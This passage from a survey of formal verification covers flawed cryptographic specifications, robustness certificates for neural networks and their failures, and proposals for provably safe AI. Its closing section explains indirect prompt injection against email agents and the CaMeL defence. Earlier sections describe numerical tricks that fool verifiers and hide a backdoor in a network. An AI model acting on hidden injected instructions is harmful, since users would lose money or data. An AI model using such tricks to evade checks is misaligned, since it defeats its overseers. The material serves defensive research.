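ML-KEM compresses some numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand y, it computes

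(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

and rounds down. The specification in libcrux added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1), probably because somebody copied the constant from the compression formula. With d = 1, expanding 0 should give 0, but the specification gives 832. A second specification error left out a conversion step, so that the formula added two quantities in incompatible forms. In both cases the actual program was right and the specification was wrong.

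The third example is a false lemma in a proof, which states that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, all fit into one bit. Any proof checker would reject this lemma, but none had been run on it. By default, the build process accepted slow proofs without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned on the full check. The project's status page still listed the module as verified.

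Kobeissi is a commercial critic, and the exchange was hostile. Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen had blocked its account and then adopted its fixes. But anyone can check the three errors against the published code. Bhargavan's statement remains accurate if "the verified code" means only the program, because none of the errors made the program compute a wrong answer. That defence doesn't help much, though, because those parts of the library had no completed proof. Bhargavan did write that the verification of libcrux was unfinished and that the repository documents what is proved.

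In the same paper, Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how they handled these failures, for example in whether they run the proofs automatically and state clearly what the proofs cover. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) also reports gaps in hax, the tool that translates libcrux from Rust into the language of the proofs. Such gaps matter because the proofs are about the translation rather than the original Rust code.

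Apple had a better experience with the same standard. Its *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026) describes proofs for ML-KEM and for ML-DSA, a related signature standard, in a library that runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. Engineers translated the C code by hand into a modelling language and used a tool to verify that the translation matches the original. They also translated the official standards by hand into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. More than 50,000 proof steps connect the two translations.

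The work uncovered a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that would have produced wrong output in rare cases. Apple believes that only formal methods could have found such a subtle error, and its existing tests might never have revealed it. The engineers also found a mistake in someone else's proof and repaired it for the values they use. Apple notes that the proofs assume the compiler is correct and, for ML-DSA, do not cover every message length. People also translated the standards by hand, which could have introduced errors like those in libcrux. But Apple ran the proofs to completion, and a wrong constant in a specification would normally make a proof about a correct program fail.

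### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, proofs of this kind took experts years. Anthropic puts the effort for seL4 at 20 person-years in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, its October 2026 announcement of OSS-Verify. OSS-Verify's AI agents wrote proofs for 123 libraries, sometimes after patching bugs they had found.

A month later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the much more famous Riemann hypothesis. The proof came out of work with Claude, the company's AI, and consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose checker verifies each step. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, several independent checks had confirmed it by the next day. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November.

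Lim and colleagues expect that the main risk will become people misunderstanding what a theorem covers. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, makes a distinction that helps to test this expectation. Trust in a proof depends on a formal question, whether the conclusion follows by the rules of the system, and an informal one, whether the conclusion means what people think it means. Computers can now settle the formal question for proofs of almost any length.

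The informal part is also easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every nontrivial zero of a certain function has real part ½. Mathematicians have agreed on what that means since 1859, and an expert can quickly compare the Lean version with the textbook one, so people can know what the 17 million lines establish without reading them.

Software has no equivalent of this agreed statement. The theorems in OSS-Verify cover only particular test programs, on inputs up to a set size. Judging what a theorem implies for other uses of a library requires knowing both the library and the test program, and someone has to make that judgement separately for each of the 123 libraries.

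The earlier cases support Lim and colleagues on where the risk lies, but give less support to the idea that it has moved. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in 2017, when proofs took far more work, were already all outside the verified protocols, and Csmith's results for CompCert were similar in 2011. Making proofs easier to produce will mainly increase the number of theorems, and probably reduce how carefully people read each one. Someone who asks an AI agent for a proof may not know its assumptions as well as a team that spent years on one.

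Making proofs easier can also reduce the same risk, because engineers can then extend them to shim layers, front ends and compilers, as the developers of CompCert and seL4 did by hand. Engineers can also prove properties of a specification. Fonseca and colleagues did this with IronFleet, proving that its specification allowed a single request to a counter to leave it at any value, which is clearly undesirable. They also broke the program deliberately to see whether verification still succeeded.

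Cryspen would have found the two wrong specifications in libcrux if it had completed the proofs, because a correct program cannot match an incorrect specification. Proofs catch such errors only if the program and the specification come from separate readings of the standard. If one AI agent writes both, it can make the same mistake in each, and the proof will succeed. Framatome guards against shared mistakes by requiring that its checking program share no code with its generator.

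### The dispute over what proofs warrant

Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how far to trust proofs about programs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others and used the result elsewhere. The three expected that proofs about programs would never earn the same trust, because they are so long and dull that nobody does this for them. Leslie Lamport replied in the same journal that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that an election cannot decide which.

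Cryptographers read and used the OCB2 result, but the error in its proof survived for 15 years, which counts against both the social process and unqualified trust in written proofs. CompCert's proof has fared better, though probably few people have read it from beginning to end. In 2019 a post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, quoted the finding by Yang and colleagues that the middle part of CompCert seemed unbreakable. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were closer to right about specifications, which still need readers to discuss them and check that they match what those readers want. The errors in libcrux had been in the specification for 18 months before an outsider pointed them out.

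James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) raised a more fundamental objection. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a mathematical object, but a running program is a physical process. How the machine will behave is an empirical matter, so no proof can guarantee it. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, replied in 1989 that Fetzer had attacked a parody of their field, but they did not dispute the gap between model and machine. Practitioners deal with this gap by writing down their assumptions about the machine so that others can test them, as in the seL4 list. Fetzer's point is correct, but it applies equally to the mathematics behind bridges and aircraft, which engineers still rely on.

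In cryptography, the argument was about the phrase "provable security". Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), examined well-known proofs and found that some contained errors and others guaranteed much less in practice than the phrase suggests. Oded Goldreich replied that their article was based on philosophical flaws and misconceptions about theoretical cryptography. The failure of OCB2 after this exchange strongly supports Koblitz and Menezes. But Inoue and colleagues found the flaw by comparing the construction with a condition stated in the original proof, and they used another proof to justify the repair. Without the original proof, it would have been harder to say what had gone wrong.

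Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot extended the criticism to security research as a whole in 2017. They argued that researchers often fail to distinguish what they have deduced about a model from what they have observed in the world, and that a proof alone never shows a deployed system to be secure. In the same year, Jonathan Spring, Tyler Moore and David Pym responded to complaints that security research is unscientific, tracing many of them to an outdated philosophy of science. Their response does not refute the narrower point about proofs, which both AKA and WPA2 illustrate. In each case, researchers attacked real devices and learned that a theorem had not protected users.

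None of these exchanges dealt with cost. In a mailing-list debate about the study by Fonseca and colleagues, Jones (2017) objected that comparing verified systems with unverified ones proves little, and argued that the useful question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Nobody has tested this for any of the systems described here. Yang and colleagues came closest by giving every compiler the same kind of test, but they did not measure how much work had gone into each one, and CompCert handles only a subset of C. When a proof took 20 person-years, spending the money on more testing was a serious alternative. That alternative is weaker now that AI agents can write the proof, although somebody still has to pay people to check what it proves.

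## Proofs about single neural networks and experiments that broke them

Nobody writes the rules that a trained neural network follows, so researchers usually prove something much narrower about it, that small changes to one particular input cannot change the output. Ordinary networks lack this property. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Attackers got around many of the early defences, which gave researchers a reason to look for proofs.

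### What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate for a network and an input x is a proof of the following statement:

for every x′ within distance ε of x, the network gives x′ the same class as x.

The most common measure of distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. For an image, ε = 2/255 means that all the pixels may change at once, each becoming brighter or darker by up to 2 of 255 steps. Another measure, straight-line distance, combines the changes to all the pixels.

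A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. With two classes, one score is enough, and the network outputs "positive" when that score is above zero. Suppose the whole network computes 2a − b from inputs a and b. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score is 1.5. If each input may move by up to 0.2, the worst case is a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, which gives 0.9. The score is still positive, so the certificate holds for ε = 0.2. If each input may move by up to 0.6, the worst case is a = 0.4 and b = 1.1, which gives −0.3. The input (0.4, 1.1) is a counterexample, so there is no certificate for ε = 0.6.

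The statement does not include the correct class, so a network that mistakes a bus for a ship, and makes the same mistake on every similar image, can have a valid certificate for "ship". When researchers test a network, they know the right answers and count only certificates for correct ones, but in ordinary use nobody has the right answer to compare with.

### How verifiers look for a proof

The worst case was easy to find in this example because the score is a simple sum. Real networks alternate such sums with nonlinear steps, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Bound propagation handles this by computing, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each value.

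Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the score

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Only one of the two ReLU terms can be above zero at a time, so the score never falls below 0.5. A verifier that uses only the range of each term, 0 to 1, gets a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the score stays positive. Such a verifier is incomplete, meaning that it sometimes gives no answer.

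A better method tracks how the values depend on x by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than 0.5x + 0.5, and ReLU(−x) is never more than −0.5x + 0.5. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the total is 1, so the score is at least 0.5, which is its exact minimum. Straight-line bounds are not always exact, but they are usually much tighter than simple ranges.

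The verifier can also split the problem into cases. If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero, and if x is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, and they cover every input, so together they form a proof. Branch and bound keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. It can make a verifier complete, which means that the verifier always reaches one of these results if given enough time. However, a network with n undecided ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so the verifier may take too long to be practical. Some complete verifiers instead translate the question into an optimisation problem and pass it to a general-purpose solver.

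Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most frequent answer. A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the answers. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved how far the input can move before the most frequent answer might change. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then

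certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16 in straight-line distance.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. It also covers only the majority answer across noisy copies, so it doesn't guarantee the network's answer to a single image without noise. But the method works on large networks. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes it as the first certified defence for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

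### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The best comparison of these tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on the same problems and on computers of equal cost. In July 2026, thirteen tools competed on 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The previous year's competition had 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The verifier can claim to have proved the property, produce a counterexample or give up.

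The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters (adjustable values). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of this network, although some of them concern changes to a single pixel. It proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models and have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. These properties allow each pixel to change by one brightness step.

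These totals depend on which problems the organisers choose, so they do not show how often an ordinary image gets a certificate. Ladner and colleagues also include results that show this for networks trained specifically to be robust and easy to verify. The table covers three of them, each tested on 10,000 images. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

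| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Correct on the original image | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Robustness reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of images right. Computing time also limits what can be proved. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each, across these three networks and three wider versions of them. The wider network for the smaller CIFAR-10 change got more images right (85.4%) but had certificates for only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on another 14.3%, so nobody knows whether the wider network is less robust.

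### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. With 32-bit numbers,

(100000000 + 1) − 100000000 = 0

because the available numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, and the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first and adds 1 afterwards, the result is 1. The order of the additions therefore matters, and it varies between programs and chips. A proof about the exact network may not hold for the one that actually runs, which is an example of a running system that differs from its model.

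In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether such small errors can invalidate a certificate. They trained one small classifier on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, and verified both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial solver. For each classifier, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified and darkened them until it could only just prove them robust. They then searched within the certified distance of each darkened image for altered versions that the running network classified differently.

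They repeated this for five ways of computing the networks' main operation, all part of the widely used PyTorch library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out, and this happened at least once with each method. The fastest and least accurate method on graphics processors accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard deliberately used borderline images in this experiment. Rounding errors are tiny, so they are unlikely to matter for an image that the network classifies with a comfortable margin, but they matter when somebody can choose the input. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses straight-line bounds. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were too loose to certify borderline images, which protected it here, but Jia and Rinard could still fool it with a network they designed.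 They warn against relying on an informal safety margin, such as verifying a slightly larger distance than necessary, because nobody has proved that the errors stay within it.

An attacker who supplies the network can do much more. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a very small network in which one step adds and subtracts huge numbers, as in the sum above. When the network runs, it does this in an order that gives the right answer, but the solver inside MIPVerify loses the small number. MIPVerify then reports that every possible input belongs to one class, although some belong to the other. The researchers tried 8,500 versions of the network with three different solvers, and MIPVerify was wrong every time.

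Anyone inspecting this network would notice the huge numbers, so the researchers spread them over 20 or 50 layers. The attack still worked in nearly all cases. Rounding switches the network between two completely different behaviours, so an attacker could use it to hide a backdoor in a network submitted for certification. Zombori and colleagues found that very small changes to the network's weights stop this attack, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

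A verifier can avoid such errors in its own calculations by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Its proof is then correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network can still behave differently. Researchers have built networks that are harmless in exact arithmetic but swap their two classes when run in one computing environment. Every sound verifier the researchers knew of gives wrong results for these deployed networks, because it analyses them as if they ran in exact arithmetic.

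Jia and Rinard considered several remedies. Exact arithmetic would remove the problem, but it is probably too slow, and the deployed network would have to use it too. A verifier could instead allow for the deployed network's rounding errors, but the proof would then cover only one way of running the network, so switching to a faster method or a less precise chip could invalidate the guarantee. Jia and Rinard therefore want developers of verifiers to state which implementations their results cover, much as seL4's developers list their hardware assumptions.

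Another remedy is to restrict the network to evenly spaced numbers. If every correct value is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always less than 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the correct value. In the extreme case, every weight is 1 or −1. The 2026 competition included three traffic-sign recognition networks that come close to this. No tool proved any of their 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, so restricting the numbers did not make these networks robust.

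Some verifiers now account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say its floating-point results are sound on ordinary processors. They do not say the same about its results on graphics processors, which PyRAT also uses for larger networks.

The competition's organisers had to account for rounding in their own rules. They used to accept counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so they could in principle credit one tool with proving the property and another with disproving it. In 2026 they ran every counterexample in a fixed software environment, and a counterexample could overturn a proof only if it violated the property without any tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but ties them to one implementation.

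### False proofs from faulty verifiers

A verifier is a large program, and an ordinary bug can make it report a proof that does not exist. In the 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every property in the vision-transformer set. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. No other tool had found a counterexample to any of the properties, so comparing the tools' results could not expose the mistake.

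For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers on particular inputs at the edge of the permitted distance, and right answers on nearly everything nearby. They then attacked the networks with the strongest automated searches available and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that these searches missed. A verifier that claims a proof for any of these cases must be wrong.

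Three of the four verifiers they tested made false claims. The 2023 version of Marabou claimed to prove 29 of 30 false properties across three networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, made false claims about networks that use average pooling, a step that replaces each small patch of an image with its average. On one such network, α,β-CROWN claimed to prove all nine false properties when it split cases by ReLU and six of them when it split by input. The researchers found no false claims by PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, but neither could handle the transformers.

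α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because they compute bounds with the same software library. The library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap and leave no gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when this was not so. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown. The shared bug also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

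VNN-COMP now awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Even so, eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty in 2026. The published totals mix false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they are a poor measure of soundness. Agate, a new tool, had 955 penalties, and its developer blames a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's own developers proposed one of the current problem sets, which contains hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT had eight penalties on it and α,β-CROWN had one.

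The organisers do not know the right answer for most problems. They accept a claimed proof unless some tool finds a valid counterexample, so a tool can score points without proving anything. SobolBox, for instance, samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and claims a proof if it sees no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", but SobolBox earned full marks on two sets of problems.

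A result from the tool ACT is harder to interpret. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. On a set of ordinary image classifiers, ACT settled about a quarter of the problems and α,β-CROWN settled 80%. ACT may have a method that suits transformers unusually well, or it may have repeated Marabou's mistake of 2023. The scores don't show which, because the designers of the vision-transformer set had removed almost all cases in which a search could find a counterexample.

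AI agents now write verifiers too. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second, settled 3,108 problems in the main track and received no penalties. That is impressive for a new program, but it is still evidence from testing.

A verifier can remove much of this doubt by producing a proof that a separate program can check. Counterexamples are already easy to check, since anyone can run the network on them. To show that no counterexample exists in the earlier example with two ReLUs, a proof can list two cases, x from 0 to 1 and x from −1 to 0, and show that a violation is impossible in each. When x is from 0 to 1, the score is 1.5 − x. A violation would require a score of zero or less, so x would have to be at least 1.5, but x is at most 1. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover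 every input and that the arithmetic in each leads to a contradiction. It can be a much smaller program than the verifier, and it does little enough computation that it can use exact arithmetic.

Omri Isac and colleagues described a verifier that produces checkable proofs in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own method. Zhou and colleagues object that each such method works only for the verifier it was built for, so they prefer tests that work on any verifier. As of November 2026, VNN-COMP did not require checkable proofs, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. The checker also has to read the network directly. If it relied on a verifier's incorrect description of an average-pooling step, it would accept a proof based on that error.

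### Altered images with valid certificates

A correct certificate can still mislead, because it covers only changes within a set distance, and distance is a poor measure of what people notice. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Adding 0.02 to each number brightens the picture by about 5 steps out of 255, which is hard to see. The straight-line distance between the two pictures is about 1.1 (0.02 × √3072), which is more than randomised smoothing typically certifies.

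Ghiasi and colleagues used this gap to attack the certificates. They changed images smoothly and kept the colour balance, so the results looked natural even though they lay well outside the certified distance from the originals. They chose changes that made the network give the same wrong answer throughout a wide region around the altered image. The smoothed classifier then mislabelled the image, in one case as a hook when it showed a black swan, and issued a certificate for the wrong label.

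The attack succeeded on every image for which the classifier gave an answer, and a more restricted version that changed only lightness succeeded on 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certified radii on average than natural images at all four noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5, for example, the altered images averaged 0.65 and the natural ones 0.47. On ImageNet, the averages were nearly equal at the lowest noise level, but at σ = 0.5 the altered images averaged only 0.38, against 0.61 for natural ones. A small radius on ImageNet might therefore suggest that an image has been altered, but the two ranges overlap too much for this to be a reliable test.

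All of these certificates are true. Every image within the stated radius of the altered swan, for example, does get the label "hook". Ghiasi and colleagues say so and warn only against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is right. As with AKA's mask, the attacker has no reason to stay within the limits the designers assumed.

Certificates can even help an attacker. A certificate rules out adversarial examples within its radius, so an attacker who can see it knows where not to search. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses this information. The attack finds the smallest successful changes 74% more often than similar attacks and reduces the median size of the change by more than 10%.

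One response is to prove robustness against more realistic changes. VNN-COMP now includes a set of problems in which a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits. Six tools settled all 72 problems in 2026, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. These proofs cover exactly the distortions that the second network can generate, so their value depends on how well it imitates real handwriting. Another set covers only tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

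Small changes to a sentence are even harder to define. One set of problems in VNN-COMP concerns two chatbot filters, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one for medical questions. The designers took each sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the variants and asked whether the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662 of them.

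Neither answer translates directly into a statement about language. A new phrasing of the same question may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply, and a counterexample may be a point in the box that no actual sentence produces. The proof also covers only a filter with about 4,000 parameters, not the much larger language model that converts sentences into numbers.

### Where the specification is clear

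Proofs are more useful when a network has few inputs and people already know what it should do. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five possible outputs. Engineers can state requirements directly in these terms, for example that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

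The property covers a whole range of situations that engineers chose for its importance to safety, whereas an image certificate covers only images close to one picture. Defining the property also doesn't require deciding which pictures look alike. Verification has also become much faster. Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each, often in a few seconds.

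They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so a quarter of the properties fail on networks that have been a standard test for years. A violation does not always mean dangerous advice, since some of the properties concern the networks' internal scores. But engineers can examine each counterexample as a concrete situation in the air and decide whether it matters, which is much harder when the counterexample is a point in a box of sentence variants. They also found counterexamples to all 50 properties in a new set on monotonicity, which means that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases.

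Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, proposed a set of problems about networks that estimate how long a component will last before it needs replacing. In some problems, the property to be proved is that the estimate stays within a given range under given conditions. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

Even in these cases, the proof covers only the network and whatever else is in the model. For one set of problems in the 2026 competition, verification tools had to determine whether a network can keep a small drone stable. To make the problems manageable, the designers replaced the equations of flight with another small network that approximates them. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems and proved 68 of the properties. Those 68 proofs show that the controller stabilises the approximate drone, but engineers still have to find out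 how closely a real drone matches it.

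## Proofs proposed for whole AI systems with unclear threat models

Engineers need the equations of flight to prove that a controller keeps a drone stable. No such equations exist for an assistant that writes emails, browses the web and pays bills, because its effects depend on the people and programs that receive its output. The trained weights describe the network exactly, but they don't describe how those people and programs will respond.

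A proof of safety for such an assistant would still need a model, a specification and assumptions. A trivial property is easy to specify, for instance that the output never contains a certain word. But people want to know whether the assistant will help somebody commit fraud or hurt someone, and that depends on facts outside the network. For example, the same paragraph about a medicine can help one reader and endanger another.

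### World models, specifications and verifiers

One proposal is to model those outside facts too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group of 17 includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy, who had helped to discover adversarial examples ten years earlier. They want developers of powerful AI to establish statements such as

the probability that the system violates specification S, according to world model W, is at most p.

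The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes the bound, ideally with a proof that others can check. This guarantee needs a world model because it also covers the effects of the system's outputs, whereas a robustness certificate covers only a network's inputs and outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide such a guarantee, since testers may miss a serious failure. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. The bridge example supports the use of theory more strongly than the use of proof, because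 engineers reduced failures with calculations, safety margins and inspections.

The proposal grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Component | Low | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
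| Specification (0–7) | 1: people judge safety by intuition | 4: formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider verifiers strong enough at level 8 or above, where a search can report how much it has not yet covered. But a high level for one component does not make up for a low level for another. A flawless proof about a level 1 simulator establishes facts about the simulator, and nobody knows how well those facts apply to the real world.

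The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where it is uncertain. This is demanding, given that several models of AKA left out a message that the published standard describes in full.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour by listing what people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe for every behaviour on the list. A longer list is more likely to include what people actually do, but it makes safety harder to prove.

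Their examples vary greatly in how hard they are to specify. For translating a program from one language to another, the specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and avoids certain kinds of security flaw. An engineer could write most of that down today. For a household robot, it includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which nobody can yet state in a form that a verifier could check.

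### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 with David Dalrymple as director. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI's proposed actions take effect only if they passed a check against a world model and a specification. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only this way.

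ARIA has since changed much of the plan. In late 2025 it cancelled a research strand that would have trained specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof. It also dropped a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, although existing projects could finish.

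Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason for the change. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include code on Android devices and software that contains AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

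Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal methods already have a record there. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. But a proof about a program that an AI wrote does not cover the AI itself, which may write a correct firewall and still give somebody dangerous advice.

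Some of the theoretical work still concerns AI systems directly. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents "in the world". Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops ways for people to check those.

### Restricting what an agent can do

A narrower approach limits what a language model's output can cause, without trying to predict the output itself. It addresses indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email. The language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and may follow the hidden instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) cites research that found such instructions on public web pages.

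In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a defence that divides the work between two language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that a supplier emailed. The planning model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. The second model reads the email and returns the two values, but it has no tools, so it can't pay or send anything. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

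If the email contains a hidden order to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger, the order has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step. An attacker could still write a false account number in the email. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin and who may see it, and the interpreter checks the labels against a policy before each action. If the policy allows payments only to accounts the user has approved, the interpreter will stop the payment to the false account or ask the user.

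The guarantee has roughly this form:

whatever the untrusted material contains, the agent takes no action that the policy forbids.

The guarantee holds for any output of the second model, so nobody has to analyse billions of trained parameters. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this as treating the language model as a black box. The guarantee depends on the interpreter, the labels and the policy, which engineers can inspect and could in principle verify.

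CaMeL makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues reported in the revised version of their paper that an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The design does not suit requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the planning model cannot write a program for them without reading the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and reports that CaMeL is much more secure than defences that limit an agent's tools or mark untrusted text in the prompt.

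Debenedetti and colleagues also stated what CaMeL does not prevent. An attacker can still make the second model summarise an email wrongly, as long as the error triggers no forbidden action, and the user might then make a bad decision based on the false summary. CaMeL also treats users as trusted, so it does not stop one who deliberately asks an agent to do harm.

Information can also leak through side channels. For example, if a program opens an outside web page once for every unread message, the page's owner can learn how many there are by counting the visits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies a related weakness in the restricted Python that CaMeL uses, where errors can redirect a running program and make it hard to guarantee where information will flow. The paper proposes a simpler language with explicit conditions and limits on repetition. In AKA, an attacker could similarly learn something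 from the type of error a phone reported.

The guarantee may need further work when the system around the agent changes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* considers groups of agents, where an instruction hidden in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to another agent. A label that the first agent attaches to text protects the second agent only if it stays attached when the text is passed on.

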